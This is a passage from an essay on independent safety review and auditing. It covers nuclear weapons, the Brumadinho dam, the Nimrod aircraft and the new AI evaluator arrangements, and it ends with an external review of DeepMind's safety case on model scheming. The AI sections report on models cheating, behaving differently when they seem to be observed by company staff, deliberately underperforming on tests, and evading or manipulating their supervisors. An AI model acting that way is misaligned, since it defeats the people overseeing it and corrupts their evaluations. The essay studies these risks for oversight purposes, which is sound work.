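The SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers, shows how long a known problem could last under these arrangements. Its warhead lacked the modern system of strong and weak links, and people had raised concerns several times since 1974 that a fire on a bomber could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. In September 1980 an engine fire burned for hours on a B-52 loaded with these missiles in North Dakota, but the wind blew the flames away from the weapons. The missiles stayed on alert bombers until June 1990, when the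 defense secretary withdrew them after the concerns had become public.

Different chairmen might not have acted sooner, since money and Cold War priorities also caused delays. But the experts already knew about the fault, so a better inspection would not have solved the problem. They needed a way to reach someone who could overrule the Air Force.

Weapon designers sometimes lacked information as well, because secrecy kept many accident reports from them.

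The panel's main remedy was to have the Defense and Energy departments jointly run a red team for each weapon system. A red team would normally take its objections to the designers, but if the two sides couldn't agree, it could go directly to the secretaries of both departments. The panel also wanted a committee that would report to the two secretaries, made up of senior civilians and retired officers, who would have no promotions left to lose.

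These proposals dealt better with careers than with methods. Sandia, for example, would have led the search for technical defects in systems that it had helped to design. The panel partly made up for this by proposing that the two rival warhead laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, chair the reviews of each other's designs. It also knew that complete independence would exclude too much expertise. Nearly everyone who understood nuclear weapons worked for a few laboratories and contractors, so the panel wanted to make it easier for these experts to take temporary government posts and then return to their old jobs.

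### The stability declaration for the Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 270 people. The dam held back tailings, the wet waste from processing the ore. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had signed a declaration that the dam was stable. The mine's owner, Vale, had chosen TÜV SÜD and was paying it.

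Brazilian rules required these declarations, and engineers supported them by calculating a factor of safety, the strength of the dam divided by the load on it. At a factor of 1, the dam is about to fail. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated 1.09 for the most worrying kind of failure, in which the wet tailings suddenly behave like a liquid. If the tailings were only about 8% weaker than estimated, the dam had no margin. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3.

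In May 2018 one of the engineers, Makoto Namba, wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably not pass and that, strictly speaking, they couldn't sign. He expected Vale to press them to sign anyway. According to prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais, Vale had also replaced consultants who were unwilling to declare the dam stable.

Official bodies have established some of this, but not all of it:

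- **The cause.** An expert panel concluded in December 2019 that the tailings had liquefied. Vale's lawyers had commissioned the panel, which examined the technical cause and not who was to blame.
- **Vale's civil liability.** A state judge held Vale responsible for the damage in July 2019, and in 2021 the company agreed to a settlement of 37.7 billion reais, about $7 billion at the time.
- **The declaration.** In 2022 Brazil's Comptroller General fined Vale about 86 million reais, having found that it submitted a positive declaration when it should have submitted a negative one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of misleading investors with fraudulent certificates. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle in 2023 without admitting or denying the accusation.
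- **Criminal guilt.** Prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide in January 2020, but there was still no verdict by early 2026. TÜV SÜD denies that it was legally responsible.

The evidence that the declaration was unjustified is strong. The claim that commercial pressure made the engineers sign it is plausible, but still rests mainly on emails and accusations. A single disaster also can't show how often paid reviewers give in to such pressure. To find that out, somebody has to change how reviewers are chosen and paid, and compare the results.

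### Two trials of outside review

Economists ran such a comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the state regulator and 473 plants over two years. In the control group, plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233 plants, the researchers made several changes together:

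- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors caught only about 12% of the violators. In that case, a plant that passed still had a 56% chance of breaking the limit, compared with 59% for all plants, so the regulator learned almost nothing from the audits.

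The new terms made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, the chance that a passing plant was in violation would fall to about 20%. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the improvement came from the worst polluters.

Some auditors worked under both systems during the trial, and they reported more honestly under the new one. That is good evidence that the terms they worked under mattered more than their character or skill. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the trial doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the new fees.

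California's workplace safety agency had been choosing some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but weren't picked. The inspected workplaces afterwards had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales.

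Random selection made this a fair comparison. Inspectors who pick their own targets tend to visit the most dangerous workplaces, which makes inspections look less useful than they are. The inspectors worked for the state and could impose fines, so employers could not hire a more lenient inspector or safely ignore the findings.

Randomness isn't always better for finding faults. In another Gujarat experiment, run alongside the audit trial, Duflo and her colleagues roughly doubled the number of inspections at some plants, and average pollution barely changed. The regulator was already sending inspectors to the plants it suspected most, and the extra visits were less well targeted. A sensible system would assign reviewers at random but let them judge where to look.

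Both successful reviews dealt with common, measurable harms. A second team could check a chimney the following week, and researchers could count injuries. Neither trial shows that better terms would help reviewers find a rare fault that nobody knows how to test for.

### What AI evaluators can see and publish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AI developers let outsiders examine private information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. Developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they know the contracts well but would also benefit from the extra work the paper recommends.

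Money is a smaller problem for some AI evaluators than it was at Brumadinho. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no funding from the leading AI developers, but it still needs their permission to study unreleased models. In CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, METR's Rif Saurous describes "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" so that the companies will keep working with auditors. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says she has heard about the same pressure from evaluators who want companies to give them access again, and she asks what they avoid saying as a result.

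Nobody has measured how much this pressure changes what evaluators publish. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol described the model's cheating in detail, which suggests that evaluators can still publish embarrassing results. But outsiders can't determine the size of the effect without knowing which reports evaluators softened or never wrote, and they can't see those.

Too little time can limit a review as much as too little access. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Even independent testers would have missed them in a one-week review.

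Access improved in the autumn of 2026, at least on paper. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He promised that those at Anthropic would have access comparable to its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

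| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish its findings |

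Depending on the task, evaluators can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to the engineers. The outside team in Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise had far less access and was the only team to miss the fault. But OpenAI chose all four organisations and announced what each would examine. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing, because its main audience is OpenAI.

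Close access to a company can also weaken reviewers' independence. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He thinks auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents are no more useful than none. But he warns that auditors who have a desk in the building and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise their friends. These two pieces of advice conflict, and no contract can fully reconcile them. It would help to rotate the people on site and have colleagues elsewhere make the final judgement.

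Chiodo also objects to Anthropic's right to remove information that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security. Anthropic says it can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could use an unredacted public report to defeat a safeguard. But the company decides what counts as sensitive, and readers can see only that something was removed. A regulator who received the full report could check whether the company had removed too much.

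Many evaluators also know the people they are reviewing. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR. None of this shows that anyone changed a finding. As with nuclear weapons in 1990, the field is small, and banning all such ties would exclude many qualified reviewers. Disclosure is a reasonable minimum, and Brundage and colleagues also propose waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction.

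Curi reports that some White House officials think the existing evaluators are too close to the AI companies, although the White House prefers that the industry police itself. Those positions are hard to reconcile, because if a former employee is too close to a company to judge it fairly, its current managers are surely closer.

An evaluator inside a company also needs an independent method. In August 2026, Transluce reported that AI models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and that they gave more cautious answers to apparent employees of an AI company. An embedded evaluator who tests a model from an employee's account might see better behaviour than customers do. Evaluators can check for this with fairly little effort by repeating some tests under different identities.

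### What the new AI auditing rules require

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether an AI developer's internal controls comply with state law. They may not review their own earlier work, or accept an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who had major responsibility for its subject at that company in the previous 12 months.

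SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires developers to be audited, but an audit can help limit their legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

These rules deal with obvious conflicts of interest but leave the developer free to pick its auditor. A pass under AB 1405 means only that the developer's controls comply with state law. California's SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company complies with a weak one. Readers might easily mistake that report for a finding that the company's models are safe.

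The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September also calls for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and courts can't enforce it. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, so the company chose who would provide the independent assessment it had promised.

Newsom had meanwhile asked state agencies and a group of experts to recommend stronger rules. Their report of 16 November, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state set minimum standards and that large developers be required to have independent testing during training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Auditors would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or skill. They would also have to give regulators unredacted findings (UA.News,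 *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*), which would answer much of Chiodo's objection.

The report also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This could protect embedded evaluators if the law treats them as contractors.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | What the developer gains | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | In OpenAI's case, the developer | Evidence that it is keeping its promise | None that a court can enforce |
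| AB 1405 and SB 813 | The developer | Possible help in limiting legal liability | None for going without an audit |
| November 2026 recommendations | The developer, or possibly the state | Compliance with a mandatory standard | Auditors could lose their licences, and the state could shut down a model in an emergency |

According to CalMatters, the report recommends only that California consider having state officials assign auditors to companies. This is among the most tentative of the report's proposals on auditors, though it has the best experimental support.

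None of the recommendations has legal force yet. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and that he wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). That would give them very little time to settle who should assign and pay auditors.

### Licensed verifiers and the credit-rating agencies

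Supporters of licensed verifiers want the government to decide what counts as acceptably safe, and private organisations to compete to find the best ways of testing for it. Developers who joined would get some protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version of this in 2023, and the nonprofit Fathom has promoted a similar one. Hadfield was also one of the four outside experts who advised on California's November report.

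There is a serious argument for having auditors compete to test advanced AI. Governments have struggled to hire people who can do this testing, and a fixed official test would soon be out of date. Competing auditors have a reason to invent better tests, as long as their customers want them.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI auditors to credit-rating agencies, which told investors how safe a bond was but took their fees from the banks selling it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that disliked one agency's rating of its mortgage securities could go to another. The US government's inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had government approval, much as licensed AI verifiers would.

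Developers who can shop for an auditor can repeat a review until they pass. Suppose each auditor has an 80% chance of finding a serious fault, and a developer can try up to three and publish the first pass. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, the detection rate falls to about 51%, even though every auditor is honest and competent. It falls further if auditors become more lenient to avoid losing customers.

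The threat of losing its licence or reputation may not be enough to keep an auditor strict, though supporters can point to Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after it failed to expose the fraud at the energy company Enron. Scholl points out that governments have since been reluctant to destroy large accounting firms, and that an auditor of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX was fined only $745,000. Standard & Poor's and Moody's paid about $1.4 billion and $860 million over their ratings, but not until 2015 and 2017. An AI catastrophe might be so rare that a lax auditor could earn fees for decades before anything exposed it.

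The comparison is imperfect because several leading AI evaluators are nonprofits, and METR doesn't depend on developers' fees the way the agencies depended on fees from the banks. Many developers also have their own reasons to find faults, since a model that attacks other companies is bad for business. But if developers paid for quick passes, new auditors with fewer scruples would probably enter the market, and legal protection would make a pass more valuable whether or not it was deserved.

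Scholl rejects random assignment as a way to save the proposal, because auditors who can't win customers by being better have no reason to improve. The Gujarat trial suggests other ways to motivate auditors. Its auditors didn't compete for customers either, but they knew someone might check their work, and in the second year they earned more for being accurate. A state could similarly plant known faults in test models, measure how many each auditor finds, and assign more work to those who find the most. Auditors would then compete on detection rate instead of on a reputation for being friendly.

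Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay reviewers from a common fund, and that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have also signed a letter asking developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. A developer would then find it harder to punish one group for unfavorable findings, and readers could compare the groups' results.

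Compulsory audits also have a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. This is a good reason to pay auditors for the faults they find rather than the forms they complete, but a weaker reason to keep audits voluntary, since a developer with something to hide could then decline.

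## Examining the argument in a safety case

An independent auditor with full access still has to decide whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. In several industries, developers must set out their reasoning and evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Reviewers who have the argument in writing can check each step instead of accepting or rejecting the conclusion as a whole. But people who set out to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't.

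### A small safety case and how to attack it

Suppose a fuel depot has to show that a petrol tank won't overflow while a pipeline fills it.

| Part of the safety case | In this example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tank will not overflow while the pipeline fills it |
| Argument | An operator watches the gauge and closes the valve in time. If the operator fails to do so, a separate switch detects the high level and closes the valve automatically |
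| Evidence | Last year's check of the gauge, and a successful test of the switch this month |
| Assumptions | The gauge and the switch do not fail together, and the switch stays in working order after the test |
| Defeaters | Doubts that would break the argument if they proved true, such as "the gauge sometimes sticks" |

A reviewer could start with the step from the two safeguards to the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want the supporting claims to guarantee the conclusion, with any extra conditions written out as "side-claims". The depot's supporting claims don't, because the operator and the switch rely on the same valve. If it jams open, the tank can overflow even if the gauge and the switch work. The depot would have to add a claim about the valve, with its own evidence, or fit a second valve.

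The evidence is also weaker than it looks. A gauge that was accurate a year ago may stick today. The test shows that the switch worked at the time, but the engineer who tested it may not have left it in working order.

A similar accident happened in December 2005 at the Buncefield depot, north of London. A petrol tank overflowed, and the vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people. The tank's gauge had stuck, as it had several times in the previous months. The switch that should have stopped the filling did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in position. A reviewer could have found the first fault by asking the operators about the gauge, and the second by checking the switch against its manual.

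Even a careful argument gets weaker as it depends on more uncertain premises. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten premises, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten premises are true is about 60%. If the doubts are not independent, the chance could be as low as 50%. The system may still be safe if one premise is false, but the argument no longer shows that it is. More evidence helps only if it reduces the doubt about at least one premise.

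### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot air pipe in the lower fuselage. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic extinguisher system, according to Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*.

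Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He had no power to compel witnesses, and some of his staff came from the Ministry of Defence. But in *Normalisation of Deviance*, Pennington considers Haddon-Cave's independence beyond doubt, given his conclusions and his willingness to name individuals.

According to the inquiry summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, engineers created the danger in three stages. They fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. The safety case, which the ministry had drawn up between 2001 and 2005, was the best chance to notice the combined effect.

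BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "open", with work still to do, and 30% "unclassified", without a risk rating. Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, which covered the risk of a fire around the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems' staff gave the impression that they had finished the job and deliberately did not reveal how many hazards remained open.

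Two other organisations should have noticed this fault. The ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company serving as independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". Either organisation could have found the fault by counting the open hazards, which required no knowledge of aircraft.

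The project team then did the third phase itself and rated H73 "tolerable". The team's leader later said they had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action (Army Technology). So the safety case had identified the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft, but the people responsible for the safety case dismissed that danger on poor evidence.

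Haddon-Cave blames much of this on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If everyone already believes an aircraft is safe, they see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. They use the safety case to document their belief and don't expect it to change any decisions.

The record behind this belief was also weaker than it seemed. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began, and the air force had started using its Nimrods more heavily in the late 1990s. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had come to seem normal. In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

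He concluded that drawing up the safety case with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. H73 was already on the list, which makes his judgement more convincing than most made in hindsight, when it is easy to see which hazard mattered.

The crews and engineers who worked with Nimrods took no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Consultants who had never examined the equipment wrote some of these safety cases, and made them long partly to justify their invoices. Auditors checked whether people had followed the procedure and paid less attention to whether the argument was any good. The public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash had already heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases.

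Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted the armed forces to write their own, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the military's aviation safety regulator (UK MAA (2014)).

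### Whether arguing for safety invites bias

Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself is a large part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she opposed basing American regulation on safety cases. Her main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence against it. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will naturally collect reasons why it is. In a 2014 email discussion headed *NYTimes*, Leveson wrote that reviewers have the same bias, and that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect.

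Leveson preferred rules based on past experience. She argued that when regulators require engineers to follow a specific process, the engineers can't choose which information to present, so there is less room for bias.

This objection is serious, and supporters of safety cases accept part of it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the risk of confirmation bias credible, though they reject some other common criticisms, such as the idea that developers write a safety case only when a system is finished. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) writes that researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

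But following a required process still takes judgement. In the same *NYTimes* discussion, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin defended safety cases by asking why the engineers who approve American civil aircraft designs did not suffer badly from confirmation bias too. After the 737 MAX crashes, it seems possible that some of them did. Boeing went through the required steps and still underrated the hazard from its new software, so the process left room for an optimistic assumption, much as a safety case does.

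In a passage quoted in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Leveson also argued that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. This comparison is weak evidence because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, and governments may demand safety cases where accidents are most likely. A fairer test would compare similar oil platforms with and without safety cases.

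The Nimrod case supports Leveson's description of the bias, but it doesn't show that writing an argument caused the bias. People believed the aircraft was safe before anyone began the safety case, and Haddon-Cave also found rushed work, poor supervision and reports that nobody read. The same people might have completed a checklist just as carelessly. Habli and colleagues point out that, for most safety activities, nobody has yet established whether they are effective.

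### Writing down the doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that complacency and confirmation bias are the main dangers. They propose a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, in which authors and reviewers look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, at every step. They must refute each defeater with a separate argument and evidence, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They also keep the refuted defeaters on file so that later reviewers can see whether anyone has already considered their doubts.

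The authors should finish only when they cannot think of any new information that would change their judgement. This is a high standard, but it depends on their imagination, and the experiment with the car that wouldn't start showed that people are bad at noticing what is missing from a neat diagram.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also recommend counter-cases, which are full arguments for the opposite conclusion. For the petrol tank, the counter-case would claim that the tank can overflow, and its writer would look for a way to make that happen. Someone writing a counter-case succeeds by finding the faulty valve, a discovery that would be an inconvenience to someone writing the safety case.

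For the Nimrod, a defeater might have been "fuel can reach the hot pipe and catch fire". To refute it, the project team would have needed to show why fuel could not reach the pipe. Otherwise, a named person would have had to accept the risk of losing an aircraft and its crew.

The weakness of Assurance 2.0 is that a careless team can dismiss a defeater as easily as a hazard. The project team did something similar when it rated H73 "tolerable". So the method probably works best if an outsider writes the counter-case and can take unresolved doubts to someone senior, as with the red teams proposed for nuclear weapons in 1990. Researchers could test this by planting a flaw in several safety cases and comparing how often reviewers find it with and without Assurance 2.0.

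### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The argument was simple:

1. To cause severe harm, a model with such aims would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is operating in.
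2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm, even if its aims were wrong.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and the terms keep the same meaning throughout. DeepMind supported the first premise with earlier research and its own analysis of possible threats, and the second with tests of related skills.

Six outsiders then used Assurance 2.0 to examine the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of them spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They first read the safety case separately, so that they wouldn't influence each other. Then they looked for defeaters at every step, worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, and wrote three counter-cases. They tried to show that the system was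 unsafe, an approach they took from Leveson.

They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft. Bloomfield also helped invent Assurance 2.0, so the project is a useful demonstration of the method but not an independent test of it.

Some of the reviewers' main concerns were about what DeepMind had claimed. It had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own threshold of over $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or had written it only as research.

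These details of wording determine what the tests need to show. A model that fails a stealth test without tools might pass with them. A single bad change to software that billions of people use could do far more damage than one to a research prototype.

The reviewers then challenged the first premise. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight of employees has stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable stealth. The reviewers responded by citing two accidents that did great damage without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost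 the company over $460 million.

CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was well below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Both incidents were honest mistakes, whereas DeepMind's safety case was about a model acting on purpose. But if a harmful change can get past ordinary checks by accident, a model might get one through deliberately by making it look like a mistake. DeepMind therefore needed more evidence for its first premise, although the incidents don't show that Gemini could have done this.

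The reviewers found the second premise somewhat better supported. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked robust stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached similar conclusions about situational awareness. They also considered expressing the strength of the evidence in numbers, as Assurance 2.0 allows, but found that the numbers would depend too much on subjective guesses. This limits the method's ability to settle disagreements about evidence.

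One counter-case was that the tests could not show the abilities were absent, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model underperformed on purpose. The other two concerned matters beyond the tests.

DeepMind had not specified how people would supervise the model in practice. The reviewers also thought the comparison with human employees was weak. AI systems work faster, can produce more than anyone has time to check, and may all make the same mistake at once. The people supervising them get tired of alerts, work under time pressure, and tend to trust automated results. The model's output might also manipulate them. To its credit, DeepMind had already acknowledged several related doubts, but it had not explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

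**Reliance on product tests.** DeepMind's argument was about what the finished model could do. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, developers also have to provide evidence about how they designed the product and how their organisation manages safety. Without this, a reader can't tell whether staff would report a worrying result or whether somebody would check a late change to the model. The evidence also has to describe what people really did, because a team can have a plan and not follow it. In the Nimrod case, the ministry's team had a safety management plan and failed to follow it.

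Some of the other criticisms matter less. For example, the reviewers listed many departures from the rules of their preferred notation, but these don't make an argument wrong. They also judged the safety case as support for a release decision, which is a stricter standard than a research paper has to meet. They could not see any unpublished safety analysis DeepMind may have had, and they praised the company for publishing an argument clear enough to criticize.

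### What AI developers have borrowed

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety cases at the University of York, think the problem goes beyond one company. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the form of a safety case without the work that should accompany it. In established industries, developers start a safety case early in a project and keep it up to date until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly discuss an argument that developers would write shortly before release, based largely on tests of a finished model.

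Aircraft makers test their engines, but they also rely on design decisions they made to prevent accidents. For an AI model, such decisions would include which dangerous material to leave out of the training data. Managers might also consider, before development starts, whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to follow. A developer who waits until the model is finished may find these decisions too expensive to change.

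The Nimrod's safety case had the same weakness, since work on it began more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service. It could describe the design, but by then separating the fuel from the hot pipe would have been expensive.

Feakins and colleagues also found problems in the arguments themselves. One published AI example supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without arguing why that evidence is sufficient. A reviewer most needs to challenge the missing step from finding no dangerous ability to claiming that there is no risk.

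Their criticism of a proposal to review "risk cases" alongside safety cases is less convincing. They point out that the Ministry of Defence had rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave had meant them to replace safety cases. But the government rejected a recommendation to change the name, and that decision is little evidence of whether a written argument for the opposite conclusion helps reviewers.

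Starting earlier also won't solve everything, because AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. They can record that they removed certain material, for example, but they need tests to find out what difference it made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose objections Feakins and colleagues discuss, would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence than on arguing for safety. The two approaches are compatible if developers collect evidence throughout development and publish any that counts against their argument.

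It is hard to say how many developers use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues name Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that have included them in their safety frameworks. Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research priority in 2024, and its researchers have since published templates and "sketches" for particular risks. But a sketch doesn't assess a real product, and a company that mentions safety cases in its framework may not have used one to make a decision. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had affected the release. They considered METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports the closest comparison to their own work. Neither paper counts how many developers have written a full safety case before releasing a model.

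Outside review will also need to become faster. DeepMind expected its safety case to cover only Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors over the following four months. The outside team needed three months of part-time work for one round of comments, and its paper is dated April 2026, eleven months after DeepMind published the safety case. Reviews this slow can improve the next safety case, but they come too late to affect the release under review.

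## Checking whether the approval still holds and whether warnings were acted on

An approval covers one design for one use, judged by the standards of the time. Any of these can change while the certificate stays the same. After first rating the hazard from MCAS, Boeing more than quadrupled the system's control over the 737 MAX's tail. The Royal Air Force flew its Nimrods harder in the late 1990s than it had before. Standards change too, so an unmodified system can fall behind what engineers have since learned to do.

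Some reviews fail even after the reviewers correctly identify a serious fault. They report it and senior people agree that it is serious, but the system stays in use for years. Such a review makes nobody safer, however good it is at finding faults. This happened with US nuclear weapons between 1973 and 1990.

### The Fowler letter

In 1968 Carl Walske set the one-in-a-million accident limit. By 1972 Sandia's engineers had developed the strong and weak links that should keep a weapon from detonating in a fire or crash. New designs could meet the limit, but many weapons already in service did not, even though their approvals were still formally valid.

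Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft were the most urgent problem, and he proposed fitting the new devices to four older types of bomb. Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, says the laboratory's senior managers reacted with anything from indifference to open opposition when they were first briefed on 1 February 1974. Opponents argued that a refit would suggest Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. A general at the AEC heard the same proposal in April and did nothing.

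Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, then put the warning in a letter to the general dated 15 November 1974. He proposed a ten-year programme to refit or retire seven types of weapon and replace four more. In the meantime, he wanted the defense secretary to hear about the risk and the AEC to recommend that the weapons stay on alert aircraft only where national security absolutely required it. This last request needed no new hardware, so officials could have acted on it within days.

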